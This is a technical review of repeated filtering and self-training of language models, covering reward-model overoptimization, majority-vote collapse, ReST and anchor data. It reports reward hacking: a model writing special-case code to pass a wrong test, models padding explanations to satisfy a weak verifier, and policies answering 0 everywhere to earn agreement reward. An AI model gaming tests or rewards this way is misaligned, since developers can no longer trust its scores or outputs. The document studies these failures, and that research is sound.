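Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

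n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

This gives 259 for the example, or about the top 0.4%. The estimate is rough, since most answers in the top 0.1% are still right, and accuracy starts to fall at much weaker selection.

Gui and colleagues show that with unlimited selection, best-of-n ends up choosing answers from whichever quality level has the noisiest scores. If those answers are poor, the result is worse than choosing at random. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) construct a case in which reward-model errors average zero at every quality level but affect only middling answers. Extreme filtering then brings true reward back to its starting average.

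Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in public data that had 32 answers per prompt on five tasks with known right answers. They tested 13 reward models on each task. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average. All six exceptions were in code generation. With three of those reward models, best-of-n did worse than random choice for every n above 1, and accuracy was 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points lower by n = 32. With a fourth, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points.

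Choosing the best of 32 answers selects only about the top 3%, which is equivalent to about one and a half rounds of keeping the top 10%. Good results from best-of-32 selection therefore don't show that a third or fourth round is safe.

### Rare, very large errors

A flaw confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until selection reaches that share. Suppose a reward model scores every answer perfectly except for a random one in a thousand, to which it adds 10 points. True reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each round of selection keeps the 10% of answers with the highest scores. The average true reward of the kept answers is 1.74 after one round and 2.43 after two. After the third, every remaining answer has the 10-point error, and the average true reward is back to 0. The average score from the reward model rises over the three rounds from 1.84 to 3.43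 to 10.

*Heavy-tailed* errors have a similar effect without a sharp boundary. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues analyse a filter that keeps answers with scores above a threshold, where the error is independent of true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to its starting value, an outcome they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. This happens because extreme scores then nearly always come from enormous errors, and answers with enormous errors are no better than average. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward instead rises without limit.

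When scores are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence from the starting model doesn't protect against reward-model errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies stay arbitrarily close to the starting model yet reach an arbitrarily high average score by very occasionally giving answers with huge scores. A single round of filtering can't freely produce such policies, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1/q when keeping the top fraction q, or by at most n when keeping the best of n. Consistent with this limit, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. Repeated rounds weaken this protection because the multipliers compound.

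Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The researchers suggest that when true reward falls in experiments, a dependence between error and quality is a more likely cause than heavy tails. But 16,000 samples give little information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, and five rounds of keeping the top 10% select answers as rare as one in 100,000.

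### The law for a single selection

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments with a gold reward model are the historical basis for predicting when true reward will fall. For best-of-n, the average gold score of the answers that the proxy ranked highest followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying different forms on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

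"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score mainly to independent noise, and β mainly to failures outside the reward model's training data. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

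The law describes averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

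### Five rounds of best-of-10

Under the idealized assumptions, t rounds of best-of-10 equal one round of best-of-10^t, so the law for a single selection also gives a curve for repeated rounds. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The proxy column assumes normally distributed scores and is measured in standard deviations, so its units differ from those of true reward.

| Rounds | Equivalent n | KL in nats | d | Average proxy score | True reward |
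|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10.51 | 3.24 | 4.38 | 1.14 |

True reward peaks after the third round, while the proxy score is still rising by half a standard deviation or more per round. The first round provides 72% of the gain at the peak and the first two provide 94%, so stopping one round early loses little. Continuing past the peak also loses little at first. If the formula held that far, the policy would not become worse than the starting model until the twelfth round.

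The position of the peak depends strongly on β. True reward would peak after one round with β = 0.4 and after eleven rounds with β = 0.1. A developer can't estimate β from proxy scores, because fitting the law requires measurements of true reward.

The calculation applies a law for a single selection to several rounds, using an identity that holds only when training is ideal. Gao and colleagues drew all their candidates from a fixed model and never fine-tuned on the selected outputs. The fifth round also corresponds to an n slightly larger than any they tested.

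### How much selection the training data can support

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they didn't yield a clear formula for the effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the KL budget in nats and M the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the gain in average true reward is at most

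σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The formula comes from a simplified model with many possible answers. Each answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward and suits a given prompt with probability p. The person collecting comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the future prompt.

In the proof, the starting policy chooses answers without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice has variance σ². For any t > 0, a standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain of a policy K nats away from the starting policy to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

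The number of comparisons, M, sets the other bound. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that wasn't compared brings no gain on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal rewards, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With 100,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.01, the data term is log(2,001), or 7.6 nats. Each round that keeps 10% of outputs uses 2.3 nats, so the data term equals about three rounds of selection. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats, so each further round needs ten times as much data.

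Three rounds is an optimistic estimate. Aouad and colleagues also prove how much gain is achievable by comparing every pair in a set of √(2M) answers. In that result, the data term becomes log(p√(2M)), which is 1.5 nats in the example, less than one round. When M is very large, this term is about half the original one and the gain is smaller by a factor of about √2, but the example, with 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, is far from that limit. Nobody has measured p for a real reward model.

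To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues varied M, the number of gold-labelled comparisons used to train each proxy, from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

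A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise. The experiments therefore strongly support slow, logarithmic growth but provide weaker evidence for the square root.

The formula gives a ceiling on the gain, which becomes flat when K exceeds the data term. It doesn't predict a decline, so 7.6 nats is not a forecast of where true reward will peak. The simplified model also ignores that real reward models can learn from one answer how to score a similar one. The proxies in the experiment must have done this, because the test prompts were new to them. A real reward model could therefore support more selection than the formula suggests for a given p.

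### Where the comparison with a single selection fails

The comparison holds if the developer ranks answers within each prompt, keeps the reward model unchanged and trains a policy that closely reproduces the kept answers. Under these conditions, splitting the selection into rounds does not change the height of the true-reward curve or where it peaks.

Fine-tuning can change when true reward peaks. Best-of-n can't select an answer longer than the longest candidate, but a policy trained on long answers may generate still longer ones, and the next round can select the longest of those. The reward model is then scoring answers even further from its training data, so true reward could peak earlier than the law predicts. Incomplete training delays the peak.

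The curve relating true reward to KL divergence depends on the training method, so the best-of-n curve can't reliably predict a trained policy's true reward from its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula, d(α − β log d). Like reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on filtered answers changes the model's parameters, but they fitted neither formula to it. Their formula for repeated rounds assumes a newly trained reward model each round, so it doesn't apply here either.

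Ranking all the outputs in a log together also makes the comparison unreliable, because the amount of selection differs between prompts. For the emotional support prompts in the earlier example, one round applies about 6 nats of selection, which is as much as three rounds of best-of-10 and close to the peak in the worked example.

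## What experiments with an unchanged reward model found

The calculations for repeated selection predict that true reward can rise for a few rounds and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Testing this requires a measure of quality that is not used in training, such as human ratings or known answers to mathematics problems.

In an early experiment, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compared training agents against a fully trained, frozen reward model with training them against one that kept learning as they played. A video game's own score can serve as the true reward, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the frozen reward model led to much lower scores.

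### ReST's scores and its human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on three translation datasets. Their reward model, Metric X, reads a sentence and its translation and gives a score without seeing a human translation, and they left it unchanged throughout. Grow steps produced new translations, and Improve steps trained the policy on the highest-scoring ones. On IWSLT 2014, a German–English dataset, the average scores out of 100 were:

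| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only (the baseline) | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, with three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Filtering accounts for 5.9 of the 6.9 points gained in the first cycle, since training on the unfiltered collection added only one point. A policy that exactly reproduced the translations kept at the last threshold would have averaged at least 95. The actual policy averaged 77.8, so a second cycle could still remove many low-scoring translations. On an internal English–Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

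Human raters then compared the baseline with several variants of ReST. They saw a source sentence with one translation from each model and scored both translations from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant scored significantly higher than the baseline, but the variants' order by human score differed from their order by reward-model score. One Grow step was best by human score, even though a second step raised the reward-model score further.

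Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, which they found less reliable as the policy moved away from the model that generated the original data. Its scores also varied much more for translations that people had rated 3 or lower than for better ones. They suspect the reward model had learned mostly from good translations. As in the earlier example of noisier scores for wrong answers, strong selection could then favour bad translations that scored well by chance. Repeating a sentence also sometimes raised a translation's score, regardless of its quality.

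Two other details fit this explanation. At each Improve step, the researchers kept the policy version with the highest proxy score, which added another round of selection by the same reward model. A variant trained with a penalty for diverging from the original policy received high human ratings, although plain fine-tuning on the filtered translations achieved higher proxy scores.

The human ratings support stopping after one round in this experiment, but they don't show that a second round made the translations worse than the baseline's. They cover only one task, with small translation models, and nobody rated a third round.

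PPO raised the proxy score by only 0.7 points, while its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues think the drop may be a sign that PPO was exploiting the reward model. But PPO normally raises the score it optimizes by much more than 0.7 points, so the set-up may have suited it badly. ReST's steady BLEU score suggests that it did no gross damage, but doesn't confirm that its 12-point gain in proxy score reflects better translations.

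After three Improve steps, selecting the best of 200 translations again at inference gave the highest possible reward-model score, above that of the human translations in the dataset. The reward model can't rank translations that all have the top score.

### Majority votes as the score

A model can also score its own solutions to problems with short final answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The model trained on these rewards by reinforcement learning. Each step used new solutions and a new vote, so the rewarded answers could change as the model did, even though the scoring rule stayed the same.

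Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote among 32 solutions picks the wrong answer about 87% of the time. If the model learned to always give the vote's winner on each of 1,000 such problems, its accuracy would fall from 40% to about 13%. If the right answer had started at 60%, accuracy would rise to about 87%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding agreement with the most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

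Shafayat and colleagues used three training sets and tested on separate competition problems. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. With problems from the MATH dataset or past AIME competitions, this peak matched training on the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, majority-vote accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The peak was 75% of the final performance from training on correct answers, which kept improving the model beyond that point. Accuracy also collapsed with MATH after more than two passes through the data.

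During the collapse, the rate of agreement and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel after deriving the correct formula. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other solutions also ended in 0.

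A model rewarded for agreement among its answers can get the maximum reward by always answering 0, which is easier to learn than how to do mathematics. A reward model for conversations doesn't compare answers, so it wouldn't reward agreement itself. But it could have an equivalent weakness if one style of answer scored well on every prompt.

### Why wrong votes help at first

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the early gains at the level of whole batches. Each training step sums the parameter changes from hundreds of problems. Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel, while errors in the same direction add up. When the batch grows from 64 problems to 256, for example, the combined effect of unrelated errors doubles, but that of a shared direction quadruples.

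The table shows how closely various rewards matched the correct one on the same solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A value of 1 means that the expected training step points in the same direction as it would with correct labels, 0 means that the direction is unrelated, and negative values mean that it is partly opposite.

| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Match with correct labels |
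|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

(The estimate of 1.01 exceeds the maximum because of sampling error.) With a fifth of the labels wrong, training would still move in the right direction if the errors were random, but mostly would not if they all penalized long correct solutions and rewarded short incorrect ones.

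The learned reward model's errors were small but shared across prompts. A match of 0.98 means a direction about 11 degrees from the correct one. Wilson and colleagues measured this only at the start of training on mathematics, so it doesn't show how far the model would drift. The result helps explain how a reward model can produce real gains at first while making the same kind of mistake on every prompt.

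Even majority-vote training fell behind training on correct labels over time. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps with each method and tested it on 500 problems. When they took a vote among 64 solutions to each problem, accuracy had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with correct labels. The gains for single solutions were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with correct labels. Majority-vote training had mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. The errors from majority-vote training also accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would.

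### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Holding back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the model continued to improve through three passes over the data. Finally, they collected the starting model's votes on every problem once and used them as fixed labels, which made training much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Fixed labels also contain mistakes, but the policy can't change them by becoming more uniform, and training changes little once the policy gives the labelled answers.

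In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) compared two of these remedies with their own method. RESTRAIN gives every answer some credit according to how often it occurs. It penalizes all 16 solutions to a problem if fewer than 3 agree, and gives less weight to problems on which the starting model was inconsistent. All the methods used about 14,000 DAPO problems for training. The figures are average percentages over four mathematics and two science benchmarks.

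| Training signal | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 19.2 |
| Majority vote at each step | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Majority vote, easy problems only | 42.8 | not reported |
| Majority vote of the starting model | 43.1 | 32.8 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| Correct answers | 51.4 | 39.6 |

On one mathematics benchmark, the Qwen model trained on plain majority votes collapsed after only 50 steps, while RESTRAIN remained stable. RESTRAIN nearly matches training on correct answers overall, largely because of its results on the science benchmarks. On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, the Qwen model averages 46.1% with RESTRAIN and 49.0% with correct answers. The method also depends on careful settings. Without the credit for less common answers, the average fell to 37.5%, below the untrained model, and doubling the penalty made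 accuracy much worse.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports that its method kept accuracy stable on three Qwen models whose accuracy fell sharply under majority voting. These results show that better scoring can postpone a collapse beyond the end of an experiment. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that it can't postpone a collapse forever. In its experiments, every method that based its reward on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers eventually failed, whatever the settings. Such methods strengthen preferences the model already has, which helps only where its confident answers tend to be right.

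### Models that judge their own answers

Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so a vote can't score them. In a self-rewarding method, one model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them according to written instructions, and trains on pairs of better and worse ones. The trained model then writes and judges the next round's answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods have mostly targeted general instruction-following and do poorly on mathematics. It proposes judging each step of a solution instead of the whole, and describes an earlier extension in which the model also evaluates its own judgements. Yu and colleagues likewise see only limited evidence that self-judging consistently improves difficult reasoning.

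Training a self-rewarding model also changes how it scores answers, so its scores from different rounds aren't comparable. A higher score may mean that the answers improved or that the scoring became more lenient. An unchanged reward model avoids this problem, but it keeps its original mistakes.

### Correct answers that teach the wrong behaviour

A filter that judges every final answer correctly can still pass on an unwanted habit. The forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved short programming problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating, with a special rule that returned the wrong output for that input.

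The experimenters proceeded as follows:

1. They added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special rules. With this prompt, it cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. An AI judge and manual checks removed the remaining cheats, which left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, including the reasoning that preceded the code.

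The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters left the system prompt in the training examples, the same answers made it cheat less. Training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on only cheating answers with the prompt. One commenter objected to this comparison because a model trained with the prompt may learn to cheat only when told to.

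The experimenters' main explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% included an intention to pass them. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model's reasoning identified a test with the wrong expected result and discussed adding a special rule, but the model then wrote a correct program. Training on this text made similar reasoning more likely, which may lead to cheating on other problems.

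Another possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs carry hidden statistical patterns that influence other models built from the same base. To test this, the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often before training, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. They may still contribute, since the effect was largest in that model.

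A commenter suggested that the filter had removed the problems on which the model tended to cheat, leaving ones where it talked about cheating but didn't do it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduced this selection effect, because the experimenters could often find an honest answer even to problems where the model tended to cheat. Another commenter suspected that the judge had missed some cheats. The manual checks found two or three, which the experimenters removed, and the main effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the main explanation more directly, and the experimenters agreed that this would be valuable.

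The experiment used one small dataset and a prompt designed to encourage cheating, and the experimenters say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The result still suggests keeping each answer's original context when filtering logs for training. Businesses that build on a model often add system prompts that shape its answers. If a developer removes those prompts before training, the next version may learn to follow the same instructions even without them.

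### Where repeated filtering continued to help

The clearest lasting gains come from tasks where a program can check the result. In Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM experiments, three rounds of self-training on MATH improved accuracy on new problems from that dataset and on GSM8K, a separate set of school math problems. The trained model showed no major decline on 23 difficult tasks of other kinds. With a vote among 64 solutions, it solved 48.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 44.0% for the starting model, so filtering had not removed the variety that makes voting useful.

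Most of the gain on MATH came in the first round, and the 0.9-point rise in the third could be due to chance. In a related test, accuracy fell slightly when Singh and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, which they attributed to variation between training runs. The second-round decline on the APPS programming problems, probably caused by overfitting, also appeared on HumanEval, a separate coding test.

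In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, a planning model improved over five generations, training only on plans that solved their tasks. Each generation also trained on solutions from earlier generations, so the training data kept solutions that the current model might no longer produce.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) fine-tuned an agent for two rounds on those of its own attempts that passed automatic checks. The agent either received information continuously ("streaming") or worked in ordinary turns. The table shows the percentage of 200 test scenarios completed by the checkpoint from each round that best balanced the two modes.

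| Model | Streaming | Turn-based |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 69.5 | 51.5 |
| After round 1 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| After round 2 | 74.5 | 68.5 |

The turn-based gain in the first round is large. The second-round changes are within the range that chance could produce with 200 scenarios.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) varied the quality of the check. A model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible for them. In two runs of 150 reinforcement-learning steps with an exact check, its average true score rose from 0.73 to 0.87. With a weaker check that tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were responsible. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the padding. Another flawed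 check did no harm, which shows that an imperfect score can be safe if training doesn't push the policy to exploit the score's flaws. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly finds that a rising reward can hide a growing share of gamed answers.

The successful experiments selected training data with a check close to the test that measured success, and they ran only two to five rounds of filtering. Filtering therefore had little opportunity to favour bad answers, and the remaining risk was mainly overfitting. With reward models for conversation, there is no assurance that the score used for filtering will match the measure of success as closely. ReST comes closest to testing repeated filtering by a learned score against independent human ratings, but it ended after two Grow steps.

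Few studies use real deployment logs, and none of the experiments in the table below filtered them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* simulates deployment with planning tasks. Meta's reports on its chatbots use production traffic but don't isolate the filter's effect. In the table, "steps" are small reinforcement-learning updates, which are not comparable to rounds of filtering.

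| Study | Scorer | Rounds or steps | Independent measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | Frozen reward model | Continuous training | Game score | Much worse in three games than with a reward model that kept learning |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Learned reward model | 2 rounds | Human ratings | Better than the baseline, but best after one round |
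| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote of the current policy | Several hundred steps | Known answers to new problems | Large gain, then collapse on DAPO |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote of the starting model | Several hundred steps | Known answers to new problems | Similar gain with stable training |
| Wilson and colleagues | Majority vote of the current policy | 20 steps | Known answers to new problems | Gain, but smaller than with correct labels |
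| Yu and colleagues | Weighted votes with penalties | Not comparable | Six benchmarks | Stable, and close to correct labels on one of two models |
| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | AI judge with manual checks | 1 round | Cheating on new problems | More cheating when training omitted the original prompt |
| Singh and colleagues, MATH | Check of the final answer | 3 rounds | New problems | Continued gains, mostly in round 1 |
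| Singh and colleagues, APPS | Program tests | 2 rounds | New problems | Gain in round 1, decline in round 2 |
| *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* | Check that the plan works | 5 generations | Planning problems solved | More than doubled |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | Automatic checks | 2 rounds | 200 test scenarios | Clear gain in round 1, uncertain in round 2 |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Exact check | 150 steps | True score on new cases | Rose from 0.73 to 0.87 |

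## Where many rounds lead: lost variety, amplified bias and changed users

The experiments with reliable checks were too short to show where a loop eventually settles. Ferbach and colleagues studied this question theoretically for a generative model that trains repeatedly on outputs chosen from its own samples. Their example is Midjourney, which generates four images for each request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so later models can train on them.

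### One round of choosing

In this model, the policy draws K outputs for a prompt. A person or a reward model picks one of them, and output k wins with probability

e^(r_k) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K))

where r is the score. This is a form of soft best-of-n, and with K = 2 it is the Bradley–Terry formula. The analysis assumes that the next policy reproduces the distribution of the winners exactly.

An output's new probability is then its old probability multiplied by

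H(x) = average of K · e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + Σ e^(r(x_i)))

The sum covers the other K − 1 outputs in the group, and the average covers all the groups that the policy might draw.

For example, suppose half of a policy's answers have e^r = 3, the other half have e^r = 1, and K = 2. A quarter of all pairs contain two high-scoring answers. Half contain one of each kind, and the high-scoring answer wins three-quarters of those. The share of high-scoring answers rises from 50% to 62.5%, so H is 1.25 for them. Four more rounds raise the share to 74%, 84%, 91% and 95%.

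### Why the score rises until the variety is gone

Write a for e^r. Choosing from a group in proportion to a gives an expected value of Σa² / Σa, which exceeds the group's plain average by

Σ (a_i − a_j)² / (K · Σa)

where the upper sum runs over all pairs in the group. This excess is never negative, and it is zero only if all the scores in the group are equal. For two independent draws, the average squared difference is twice the variance, and Σa can't exceed K times the highest possible value, e^(r_max). Putting these together gives the main lemma of Ferbach and colleagues:

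average of e^r after the round ≥ average before + (K − 1)/K · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

In the example, the average starts at 2 and the variance at 1. The lemma therefore guarantees an average of at least 2.17 after one round, and the actual average is 2.25.

The average can't rise above e^(r_max), so the gains must eventually shrink to zero, and the variance with them. The average can't level off below that limit, because the share of outputs scoring close to the maximum never falls. As long as the average is well below the limit, those outputs keep the variance above zero, so the average keeps rising.

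If the starting model gives the highest-scoring outputs nonzero probability, the policy converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. Outputs with the same score keep their original proportions, because H depends only on the score. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so for a single prompt the limit will usually be one answer.

The paper's title refers to optimizing human preferences, which the theorem supports when people choose according to what they want. The same proof guarantees only a higher proxy score if a reward model chooses instead.

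### The shrinking penalty

When K is large, the sum in the denominator of H approaches K times the policy's average of e^r. One round then multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales, and t rounds multiply it by e^(tr) and rescale. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales, so t rounds produce the same policy as a penalty of β = 1/t. Running ten rounds instead of one therefore has the same effect as cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.1, which a developer may do without intending to.

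A weak penalty makes small differences in score decisive. Suppose two styles of answer are equally good and equally common, but the reward model scores one 0.1 higher. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer that style 52.5% of the time. With large K, that style's share of the policy's answers reaches 73% after ten rounds and 95% after thirty.

Best-of-n works much faster because it depends only on which answer scores highest, not on the size of the gap. If every answer in the favoured style scored 0.1 higher than every answer in the other style, best-of-4 would raise the favoured style's share from 50% to 94% in one round. Real scores vary within each style and overlap between styles, which slows the shift.

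### How a neutral-looking score skewed the output

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They started with a model trained on 50,000 real images. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 for retraining.

In one run, the score was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes, as intended. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any class. This score wasn't defined in terms of a particular class, but confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more uneven. Three independent runs gave similar results.

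Precision, a measure of how realistic individual generated images are, went up, but the Fréchet inception distance, which compares whole collections of generated and real images, worsened sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the worsening mainly to the uneven classes. A developer who reads filtered answers one at a time could likewise miss a loss of variety, since each answer may look fine.

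Selection causes this loss of variety, even with unlimited samples and perfect training. In *model collapse*, by contrast, models trained on their own unfiltered output gradually lose rare kinds of output through sampling and fitting errors. A few rounds of selection may remove little variety, as the voting results after three rounds of ReST-EM showed.

### Anchor data limits the drift and the gain

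Ferbach and colleagues also studied training sets that include anchor data. Let p_ref be the distribution of the anchor data, called the reference, and λ the ratio of chosen outputs to anchor data. The next policy is then

p_new(x) = p_ref(x) / (1 + λ) + λ · p_old(x) · H(x) / (1 + λ)

If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), however many rounds follow.

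To prove this, suppose no output is currently more than C times as likely as under the reference distribution. Since H is at most K, the next round can raise this multiple to at most (1 + λKC) / (1 + λ). Setting C = 1 / (1 − λ(K − 1)) makes this expression equal to C, so a loop that starts at the reference can never exceed this multiple. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the multiple, so it can't exceed log C.

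With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, C is 2.5 and the limit is 0.92 nats. The drawback is that five-sixths of every training set is anchor data. The limit also applies equally to excellent and overrated answers. The table follows a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the starting model's output and always outscores the rest under best-of-4.

| Round | Without anchor data | With λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
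| 1 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 2.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 2.3% |

The anchor data has prevented serious harm if these answers contain an invented phone number, but it has prevented nearly all of the improvement if they are the only correct answers to a hard question. The average of e^r still rises above the reference level, but the guaranteed gain is only λ/(1 + λ)³ times what the lemma guarantees for one round without anchors, which is 12% for λ = 0.2.

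In practice, less anchor data than the theorem requires may be enough. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the classifier-confidence run with λ = 0.5, which made two-thirds of each training set real images. The class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theorem covers λ = 0.5 only if K = 2.

### Misleading choices and models that share data

Under the large-K update, one round changes the average of any quantity f by Cov(f, e^r) divided by the average of e^r, both taken over the current policy's answers. If f is true reward, its average rises only if f and e^r are positively correlated over those answers. The answers change each round, so a positive correlation on the starting model's answers doesn't guarantee that true reward will rise in later rounds.

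*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) analyses a related case, in which a fraction φ of the choices follows some other reward instead of the users' reward r. The choices that follow r add a gain proportional to the variance of e^r, and the others add a term proportional to the covariance between the two exponentiated rewards. Users' reward still rises if that covariance is positive, but it can fall if the covariance is negative.

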